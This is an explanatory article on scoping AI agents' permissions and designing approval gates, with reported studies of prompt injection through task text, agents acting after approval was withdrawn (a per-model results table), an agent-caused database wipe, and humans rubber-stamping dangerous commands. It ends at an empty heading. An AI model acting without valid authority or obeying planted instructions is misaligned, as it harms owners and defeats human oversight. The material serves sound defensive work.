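With a common kind of GitHub token, a coding assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would have prevented a reported attack in which planted text led an agent to publish private code. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing to the repository. A broad token is tempting because the user doesn't have to replace it for each task.

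A single set of permissions can be both too broad and too narrow. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide which files a coding agent should be able to read, change or run in 120 tasks. Leading models often left out files the task required and, in the same answer, allowed access to files it didn't. Longer reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error.

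Splitting the job into two steps helped. A model first planned how it would carry out the task and listed everything it might need, then checked whether each item was necessary. This raised the success rate on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model. Noyan's classifiers predict all the permissions in one step, so a second check might help them too, though nobody has tested this on Noyan's tasks.

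A task sometimes has no single smallest scope. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, calls one set of permissions smaller than another if the larger set also allows everything the smaller one does. By this definition, two sets can each be enough for a task, with neither smaller than the other. For example, either of two permissions is enough to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One opens 286 operations in 10 services, including some that change data. The other opens 565 operations in 27 services, all of them read-only. An operator who worries most about damaged data should choose the second, and one who worries most about leaks might prefer the first.

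Xu generated tasks from the permission catalogues that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 30% and 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, had no single smallest scope, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. These figures describe the catalogues and don't measure how often real agents encounter the problem. Microsoft's risk ratings don't always help in choosing between scopes. For one task, Microsoft gives the same rating to a permission that allows 355 operations and one that allows 11.

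Xu also had six leading models choose between sets of permissions. In 22% of cases, they picked one set when another was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the scope.

The permissions a task seems to need also depend on the agent's plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of writing a report. An agent could process a few approved records locally, or send a larger set to an outside analysis service. The agent would need every permission it requested for the second plan, but the task doesn't require those permissions because the first plan would also produce the report. Zhou and Zhang want the agent to look first for a good enough plan *π* that satisfies *A(π) ⊆ G*, where *A(π)* is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* is the set the agent already has. They want it to ask for more permissions only if it can't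 find such a plan.

Parkinson and colleagues would encourage this by putting a price on permissions. The agent would start with very few and could borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan would draw on a budget that refills gradually, and riskier permissions would cost more. The model could see the prices when choosing a plan and could return permissions it no longer needed. This is still a proposal. A separate program would have to enforce the budget, because a model might ignore the prices.

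Surapani and colleagues want researchers to judge any such method by the legitimate actions it refuses and the work it makes for users, as well as by the attacks it prevents. The right balance also depends on the permission. If the checkout agent can't read a log it needs, the shop loses sales while the agent waits, whereas unnecessary access to that log may do little harm. Unnecessary permission to delete the orders table could do far more harm than withholding that permission when the agent needs it. Noyan's recommended setting reflects this difference by requiring 80% confidence for the riskiest permissions and only 40% for the safest.

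### When the task description is poisoned

A task classifier bases the scope on the task description, so anyone who can alter the description can influence the scope. Noyan writes that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". The risk is small if the shop's engineer types the request. But suppose the shop's monitoring system starts the agent automatically, and the task description includes an alert that quotes the failing order, along with the customer's delivery note. If the customer had written in the note that the repair also required the customer table, the classifier might grant access to that table before the agent started work.

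Role limits stop a poisoned description from getting an agent more permissions than its role allows, though they added almost nothing in Noyan's main results. The protection is modest for engineers, whose role in Noyan's company has permissions worth 26 of the 31 points, or 23 after the ban on risky combinations. All of Noyan's test tasks were honest, so the study doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed.

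A better defence is to keep untrusted text away from whatever sets the scope. The strongest comparison system in *Authority Is Not a String* sets its policy from a trusted task description and a cleaned-up outline of the project, before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written. PAuth's language models likewise receive only the signed task and descriptions of the available tools. But if a user pastes a customer's message into the task and signs it without noticing a planted sentence, PAuth will treat that sentence as part of the task.

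The agent still has to learn from untrusted text, because the checkout logs identify the faulty order. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that settles a choice within the agent's scope and a request to widen that scope. If an agent is allowed to send a report to a partner's contact person, it can use a trusted directory to find out that this is Alice. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob is a request for a new permission, which the document has no authority to grant.

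In the same way, the shop could give the agent permission to correct one order and let it use the logs to find which one. Nothing written in the logs should add the customer table to that permission. If the agent decides it needs the table, it should have to ask an engineer, and the request should show where the idea came from. An engineer might accept a database error as a reason, but not a customer's delivery note.

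## How does an approval gate tie a decision to the change that runs?

The checkout agent has found the faulty order and is now allowed to update it, but its scope permits any currency, so a person still has to confirm that euros is right. Between the approval and the database change, the agent could send a different request, a colleague could correct the order by hand, or the approver could withdraw approval. The gate has to ensure that the write that runs is the one the person approved and that the approval still applies.

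*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published flaws in three agent products, all since fixed by the products' makers. In 12, the product ran something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after the facts behind it had changed. Thirteen of the 17 flaws concern one product, so the sample doesn't show how common such flaws are.

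*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture for programmers, states the rule a gate should enforce: an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal. So an engineer who approves "fix the checkout" hasn't yet approved any particular change.

### The path of one write

In the checkout repair, the correction would go through these steps:

1. The agent asks to set the currency of order 58213 to euros. The gate, which runs outside the sandbox, receives the request before the database does.
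2. The gate rewrites the request in a standard form.
3. It saves the request and the state of the task, and tells the agent that the write is waiting.
4. It reads the order from the database and shows an approver what would change.
5. The approver proves who they are, and accepts or refuses.
6. The gate records the decision in the audit log.
7. It checks that the approval still applies.
8. It sends the write to the database once, and the credential proxy adds the credential.

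Anything an agent states in its request is an unverified claim. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against a policy, treats each intercepted call as untrusted data and reads the relevant facts from the service itself, so an agent can't pass the check just by writing that the customer has already approved. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the check in a gateway on a different machine from the agent, and the gateway looks up the real credential only after it has authorised the call. It also links each call to a signed message from the user who asked for the work. A gate needs this link to stop people from approving their own requests.

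The standard form matters because similar requests can do different things, depending on a default setting or a database address stored in a file. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that turns each request into a "canonical action manifest" and rejects any field that its policy doesn't classify. For database commands, shell commands and configuration files, the gate also has to work out and authorise their effect, which depends on the system that interprets them. The `prisma migrate diff` command that wiped a developer's live database looked like a comparison, but its full form would have included the live database's address.

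Santos-Grueiro tested this gate in 400 episodes with coding agents. No unauthorised effect got through, and the agents safely completed 231 of the tasks. Some of the rest failed because the gate refused a request or couldn't parse it, so its strictness probably prevented some useful work.

*Agent-First Tool API (2026)* describes a system that saves a paused task by storing the tool's name, its arguments, the exact targets and a risk assessment. The agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and can work on something else while it waits. After approval, the system runs the saved call instead of having the model generate it again, so the arguments can't change. If the approver refuses, the agent gets the reason.

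The saved call has to stay outside the sandbox so the agent can't edit it. If the agent keeps working while its request is pending, it could still change the order the request concerns, which is one reason for the gate to check again before it runs the write.

### What the approver accepts

To prepare a bound approval for the currency correction, the gate might save this description of the write:

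```json
{
  "operation": "update",
  "target": "orders-db.shop.example/orders/58213",
  "arguments": { "currency": "EUR" },
  "resource_version": 3
}
```

The database adds one to the version whenever anyone changes the order. The gate computes a digest of these lines, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. The approval then refers to the write by its digest:

```json
{
  "write_digest": "SHA256_OF_THE_WRITE",
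  "approver": "engineer-04",
  "issued_at": "2026-12-05T11:40:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T11:55:00Z",
  "nonce": "approval-92c1"
}
```

The nonce is an identifier that the gate accepts only once. UT Austin's sample code uses the same parts, including the 15-minute limit. Before running anything, the code checks the time, recomputes the digest from the current request, compares it with the approved one, and marks the nonce as used.

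*Agenra* (2026), a language for defining agents' permissions, also includes the identity of each value in its approvals, so the same text under a new identity needs a new approval. In the shop, this could distinguish between a "EUR" that the agent took from the invoice and one that it took from a delivery note.

Banks in the European Union follow a similar rule for online payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires them to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to tie the authentication code to both. The code becomes invalid if either changes, and the bank may accept it only once. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the listed payees. Banks must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

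The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technique, so the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the EU is replacing the underlying law and that its Council adopted a position on the successor on 29 October 2026.

An amount and a payee describe most of what a payment does. The effect of a database update depends much more on what the database already contains, so approval of an update also needs to include the resource version, which the payment rule doesn't include.

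Approval requests in some agent tools contain less detail than a bank would require. Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, shows a sample message to an outside approval service. The message gives the action as "transfer" but omits the amount and the recipient, so an approver who saw only this message wouldn't know which transfer they were approving. The reply contains a decision, a name and a reason. However, according to Santos-Grueiro, a design decision that Microsoft accepted for the toolkit in September 2026 does bind each approval to one action.

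### What the approver sees

An approver can't tell from a digest what a request will do, so they rely on the description on the screen. If the agent wrote that description, it could describe a correction to one order when the saved request changes thousands, perhaps because the agent misunderstood its own command. The gate should therefore generate the display from the saved request and data that the gate reads itself.

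| Shown to the approver | Checkout correction | Where the gate gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Order 58213 in the live orders database | The saved request |
| Current value | No currency | The database |
| New value | EUR | The saved request |
| Rows affected | 1 | A count in the database, using the request's own conditions |
| Evidence | The customer's invoice is in euros | The invoicing service |
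| Way back | Clear the field, unless checkout has already charged the customer | A rule that the shop wrote for this kind of change |
| Agent's reason | Checkout hangs on orders without a currency | The agent, labelled as unverified |

The row count reveals a mistake that is easy to miss in a command. Suppose the agent had asked to set the currency to euros on every order that had none. The command would look much the same, but the count might be 4,000, and some of those orders might be from customers who pay in dollars.

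Reverting a change doesn't always undo its effects. Once the correction lets checkout charge the customer, clearing the currency field doesn't return the money. The approver should see this before accepting, and the display should clearly mark any change that can't be undone at all.

Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* documents software that shows approvers most of this on a card. The card contains the action with a digest of its arguments, the agent's stated intent shortened to a fixed length, an estimate of the impact, and an undo procedure or a marker that the change is irreversible. Bernstein also adds a hash of the whole card to its audit log, so that after an incident investigators can check what the approver was shown as well as what they decided.

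Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives an example from Azure SRE Agent. The agent reports that a service is using 94% of its memory and recommends a restart. It cites a climb in memory use since 1:30 AM, the absence of recent deployments, and a similar problem that a restart fixed before. The approver sees this above buttons to approve or deny. These are good reasons for the restart, but the agent selected all of them. The message doesn't mention how a restart would affect people using the service at the time, which a gate could add from its own records.

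Even an accurate display works only if the approver reads it, and people don't always do so.

### Which later changes void the approval

After engineer 4 accepts the correction, the gate would treat these events as follows:

| Event after approval | What happens to the write |
|---|---|
| The agent changes EUR to USD | Refused: the digest differs |
| The agent picks another order | Refused: the digest differs |
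| A colleague fills in the currency by hand | Refused: the order is now at version 4 |
| The customer cancels the order | Refused: the order is now at version 4 |
| A colleague changes a different order | Runs: order 58213 is still at version 3 |
| Engineer 4 withdraws the approval | Refused: no live approval remains |
| Sixteen minutes pass | Refused: the approval has expired |
| The agent sends the same request again after it has run | Refused: the nonce is used |

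In each refused case, UT Austin advises stopping and preparing a new request, and never extending the old approval to cover it.

A check even one second before the write leaves a gap in which somebody could change the order. The database can close that gap by making the check part of the write:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET currency = 'EUR', version = 4
WHERE id = 58213 AND version = 3;
```

If the order is no longer at version 3, the database finds no matching row and changes nothing. The operation is atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen between the check and the change.

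The shop has to choose what the version covers. With one version per order, a customer who edits their delivery note would void the unrelated currency correction. With one version for the whole database, any sale would void it. Santos-Grueiro tested nine cases in which something changed but the write was still authorised. The gate refused all nine writes when approvals depended on a counter for the whole service, and allowed all nine when they depended only on facts relevant to the write. It stopped all six harmful cases either way, so the narrower dependency was no less safe in these tests. However, someone has to decide correctly which facts are relevant.

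### Running it once

Suppose the gate sends the correction and the connection drops before the database replies. The write may have run, but the gate has no confirmation. Running it again would do no harm here, because setting the currency to euros twice has the same result as setting it once. Repeating a refund, however, could pay the customer twice.

*LEANGUARD* records each operation before running it. If the result never arrives, the record prevents a second attempt while the outcome is unknown. *Agenra* likewise uses up an approval even if the tool fails. Both designs limit each approval to one attempt, but neither can guarantee that the attempt succeeds. If the reply is lost, the gate should read the order to find out what happened. If the currency is still missing, the agent needs a new approval.

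### When nobody answers or something breaks

A gate fails closed if every fault stops the write from running. In Microsoft's toolkit, the action doesn't run if the approver refuses, nobody answers within the time limit, or the program that collects the decision crashes or was never set up. A gate needs one limit on how long a request waits for an answer and another on how long an approval lasts. The first is five minutes by default in Microsoft's toolkit, and the second is 15 minutes in UT Austin's code.

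The toolkit's sample policy is less strict than its error handling. By default, the policy allows any action that no rule mentions, so any kind of write left out by mistake never reaches an approver.

A gate that fails closed blocks any change nobody has approved, so if checkout breaks at night while the on-call engineer is asleep, the shop loses sales until morning. Even so, a UT Austin lecture warns programmers never to treat an unavailable operator as permission. It suggests an emergency route instead, with stronger proof of identity, fuller logging and a review afterwards. It also recommends that a refusal include the reason, the current state of the system and a proposed next request that the gate has prepared but not run. The engineer can then decide quickly after waking up.

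The audit log can fail too. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026) describes a fault in software for a website management system. When the program couldn't save an approval, it logged a warning and carried on, so a destructive tool call could run with no record of who had approved it. The gate should save the approval first and run the write only if the save succeeds. A refusal doesn't have to wait for the record, since nothing will run.

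TYPO3's second fault was that one of its interfaces compared the digest of what the approver had reviewed, while another supplied no digest. The comparison should happen in the gate so that no interface can skip it.

When the gate crashes, the write stays blocked only if the agent has no other route to the database. The egress control and the credential proxy have to enforce this. For example, the proxy can withhold the write credential unless the gate confirms an approval.

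### Authority at the moment of the write

The version check in the database protects against changes to the order, but it doesn't detect a withdrawn approval. If engineer 4 withdraws at 11:45, the order is still at version 3, and the database would accept the correction. Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment when the change becomes permanent, the service must have complete and current evidence that somebody has authorised this exact effect. The evidence is of five kinds:

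| Evidence | What it establishes | Checkout correction |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | Engineer 4 hasn't withdrawn |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval are still true | The order is at version 3 |
| Dependency | Everything that must come first has finished | The shop has saved a copy of the order |
| Binding | The request is the one the approver accepted | The digests match |
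| Eligibility | The agent may still act on this task | Nobody has cancelled the repair |

These facts may come from different systems. The approval service records the grant, the database stores the version, and the harness tracks whether the task is still open. Each system could report its fact correctly without the combined facts authorising any change.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. A program that checks each kind of evidence separately would find a live approval, which is approval 3, and evidence for the current version, which came with approval 4. Both checks would pass even though no live approval covers version 8.

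The error is in the order of the logic. Let *J* stand for a justification, meaning one approval together with all the evidence that belongs to it, and *k* for a kind of evidence. The separate checks require:

*for every k, there is some J that supplies valid evidence of kind k*

The correct rule is:

*there is one J that supplies valid evidence of every kind k*

Each piece of evidence carries its justification's identifier, and the service enforces the rule by rejecting any combination of evidence with different identifiers. An expired justification doesn't invalidate another, so if approval 4 were still live, the change could go ahead on that approval alone. Santos-Grueiro proved with a computer proof checker that the rule has these properties, provided the systems that supply the evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier. The mixed-evidence error has appeared only in cases built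 for the tests, and none of the 17 published flaws was of this kind.

Withdrawn approvals are a more ordinary problem. In one experiment, five models each carried out service tasks in which a fact's owner changed it partway through, for example by withdrawing approval or moving a resource to a new version. The agents had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Some agents received no signal that the fact had changed, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the status. The table counts the tasks that agents completed without valid authority when nothing in the service stopped them.

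| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's service refused some requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models because they couldn't see some of the changes. But their ordinary tools could reveal 14 of the 36, and in those cases GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority eight times and Gemma 13 times. A notice helped every model, but a status tool helped much less, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the others often didn't use it.

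Even a careful agent can't always prevent an approved write from running after the relevant facts have changed. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause a tool call for approval and run it when the approval arrives, without checking whether anything has changed. The model does nothing between the approval and the write, so it can't catch the change. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during the pause, and LangChain ran all 28 affected writes. With a commit-time check added, none of them ran.

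The tests also showed that when several writes are approved together, one can run on an outdated approval. All five models grouped two changes to the same ticket, and the approver accepted both at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second, but LangChain ran the second change anyway. An agent that needs to change two fields of an order should put both in one write.

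A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In another test, agents were told to fix a bug and publish the code to production, but their approval for production was silently withdrawn before they published. Without a check on the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to production in all 12 runs. With the check, they never did, and in 11 of the 12 runs they used a test site for which they had separate approval. The instructions had named that fallback, so the result shows that capable agents can follow a permitted alternative, but not that they would find one unaided.

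When approvals and orders are in separate services, the database can't check the approval and change the order in a single step. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, handles this with a reservation. The approval service checks the justification and issues a permit that works once, for one exact effect, within a short time. The database uses up the permit as part of the write. If engineer 4 withdraws after the approval service issues the permit, the write can still run until the permit expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes slow writes more likely to miss the deadline. With 16 programs writing to different records from separate processes, about 96% of the writes finished in time when permits lasted 100 milliseconds, and at least 99.69% did when permits lasted 300 milliseconds.

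CommitGate's initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The whole process, including the permit and the write, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average. Even 57 milliseconds hardly matters next to the minutes a person may take to answer. A database that performs all the checks itself is equally safe, so a small shop with its approvals and orders in one database may not need CommitGate.

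If the shop forgets to list a relevant fact in the policy, such as whether the customer has already paid, the service won't check it.

### Who may approve

An engineer who asks for a change usually already thinks it is right, so their approval adds little. Separation of duties means the person who requests a change can't also approve it. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an early draft, not a standard, describes signed proof that an authorised person approved one exact action. Under the draft, whoever initiates an action can't approve it, and an approval becomes permanently unusable once somebody has used or refused it.

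In Azure SRE Agent, a Standard User can request an action but only an Administrator can approve it, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. An Author can design agents but can't approve their actions. The service enforces these limits on its servers, so it rejects an unauthorized action even if the interface shows the button by mistake. But roles alone don't separate duties, because an Administrator can also make requests, and Microsoft lists nothing an Administrator can't do. To stop engineer 17 from approving their own correction, the gate has to compare the requester's name with the approver's on each request.

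The comparison is useful only if the gate can verify who is answering. In Microsoft's tutorial, a short program approves a transfer and enters a treasury address as the approver. This is only a demonstration, but it shows that a name in a reply doesn't prove who sent it. A software package on pkg.go.dev (2026), an index of Go code, requires a cryptographic signature. The approver uses a phone, laptop or hardware token to sign a statement of the action, its scope, a nonce and a validity period. The agent can't produce that signature, provided the approver's key never enters the sandbox. The signing device should also display the gate's description of the change, so that the approver sees what they are signing.

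The approver should also have authority over the thing that will change. Azure SRE Agent checks this in one situation. If the agent lacks permission for a command, an Administrator can lend it their own, and the button changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions" to make this clear. If the Administrator lacks the permission too, the command fails. For an ordinary approval, the agent uses its own identity, and Microsoft describes no such check. An Administrator might therefore approve a change they couldn't make themselves, which is another instance of the confused deputy problem. The shop could avoid this by having the gate check that engineer 4 may edit orders before it accepts the approval.

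Lending permissions is risky because it gives the agent access that its task-scoped credential excludes. An engineer in a hurry to fix the checkout may see the button as just one more approval. The gate should require a separate decision for the loan and revoke the permissions when the command finishes.

For deleting data or replacing a system's main key, UT Austin recommends two approvers or the emergency route. Naming two groups in a policy doesn't ensure that both must approve. The first rule in Microsoft's sample policy lists both the treasury and compliance teams for transfers, but in the demonstration a single decision allows the transfer.

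The two approvals must also belong to the same justification. Under commit-time authorization, any one complete justification is enough, so if the shop stored each approval as a separate justification, either person could authorize the deletion alone. Santos-Grueiro shows the alternative by adding a required review from a separate source to an existing policy, which made the old justification invalid until it included the review. For a deletion, the shop would require both signatures on the same digest. If the second approver asked for a smaller deletion, the digest would change, and the first approver would have to sign again.

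## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

An approval gate can ensure that the database runs exactly the change an engineer approved, but not that the engineer read it first. In 2026, several researchers asked people to approve requests that should have been refused. People approved some of them in every test, with the share ranging from about 10% to nearly 90%.

People were careless with such prompts long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, and a 2013 study which found that the effect of a browser security warning depended strongly on its design. In 1983, Bainbridge described a related "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator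 gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine needs help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents and also warns of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

Someone might approve a dangerous request because they have seen so many harmless ones that they no longer read them, which psychologists call habituation. They might read the prompt but find nothing in it that shows what the command would do. Or they might know too little about the system to realise that the result would be harmful. It matters which explanation is right, because the remedy could be fewer prompts, more informative prompts or different approvers. The explanations also predict different results:

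| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Habituation | People catch fewer dangerous requests after a long run of harmless ones |
| Hidden effect | People catch more when the prompt shows what would change |
| Lack of knowledge | People who know the system catch more than others who see the same prompt |

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest controlled experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode is its automated reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command couldn't run, whatever the tester chose.

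Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. The automated reviewer alone would have stopped 937 commands, and the two together would have stopped 943.

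Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

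The test may also understate how well people catch dangerous commands at work. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and they could reasonably have assumed that no command would do lasting damage in a test environment. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands. If they refused some of those too, part of the 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands didn't come from recognising danger.

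Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default for many customers. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code contributions. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops prompt injection.

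A catch rate of 13.6% is still hard to dismiss, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals. But the study is a poor model of a production gate. The shop's approvers would see fewer requests, for a system they know and depend on. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if they do so much more carefully than the testers did.

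### What users do at work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through without reading. The figure was 93% in its earlier post on auto mode. But an approval rate can't show carelessness by itself. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, someone who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9% of them.

The same product's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently still judge what the agent proposes. But a plan describes the work in ordinary language and probably appears much less often than a permission prompt, so habituation and hidden effects could both explain the difference. Users may also reject a plan just because they would prefer another approach.

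Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses with no known victim. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough, and a few reports involved both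 problems. These counts don't show how often approval fails, because someone who refuses a bad command and loses nothing has little reason to publish a report.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with and without manual approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm with a severity of 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

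This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have had different tasks and habits. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run without a prompt, under a user's own "allow" rule. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use.

Users who approve fewer prompts may still be supervising the agent. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often. Interrupting can work while an agent edits code, since the user can restore an earlier version, but it would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database.

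### Rules that people set in advance

People who judge requests badly one at a time might do better if they set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which included handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request. They included buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

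One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an automated reviewer hadn't allowed, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automated reviewer first | Standing rules |
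|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the design with an automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

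People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no necessary action.

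Yan can't say why this group approved more requests than the others. People may have used "never" for actions they would have refused anyway, leaving the more acceptable requests as prompts. That would explain only part of the gap, because even if they had refused all 31 actions their "never" rules blocked, they would have approved 58% of the requests, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

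People also approved actions that they had earlier told Yan the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where they later chose "ask" for that kind of action and received a prompt about it. People in all three groups still reported a strong sense of control.

Yan added some people to the standing-rules group late, without random assignment. However, the difference was similar, at 25.0 points, among the first participants, whom the software had assigned at random. The simulation didn't risk anyone's real money or messages, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own accounts.

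None of the three explanations fits these results well. Each prompt described the data, recipient or amount in plain language. Most people spent about two minutes on their decisions, which left little time for habituation, and the groups with fewer prompts were no stricter. Perhaps people considered whether an action seemed useful instead of whether they had requested it. For example, about nine in ten allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. An engineer could approve an unnecessary restart for the same reason. A policy that returns "ask" for every write leaves that judgement entirely to the engineer.

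### Evidence for habituation

Developers describe habituation in their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones.

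People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers may be lower. Time pressure, like repetition, can lead people to stop reading carefully. Another interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of the agent's work. An engineer whose shop is losing sales every minute would be under similar pressure.

Results from a browser game suggest that people can recognise dangerous commands when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who had to approve or refuse an agent's commands under a time limit. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous ones. The people and commands weren't matched, but much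 of the gap is probably because the players expected threats. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, whereas the testers saw a single dangerous command and had no warning.

Dangerous requests are probably even rarer in production, so the shop's approvers could easily get used to saying yes. Players in the game also missed more threats towards the end of a session, which is consistent with habituation, though Wauters notes that they may have been rushing to finish in time.

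*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each approval request. In the model, once requests pass a certain number, each additional one makes the system less safe because it uses up attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one. Requiring approval for everything could therefore protect less than requiring it only for a few important changes, though the limit for a real engineer is unknown.

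In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. If these self-reports are accurate, letting reads run without approval may lead people to review writes more carefully.

### Evidence that prompts hide the effect

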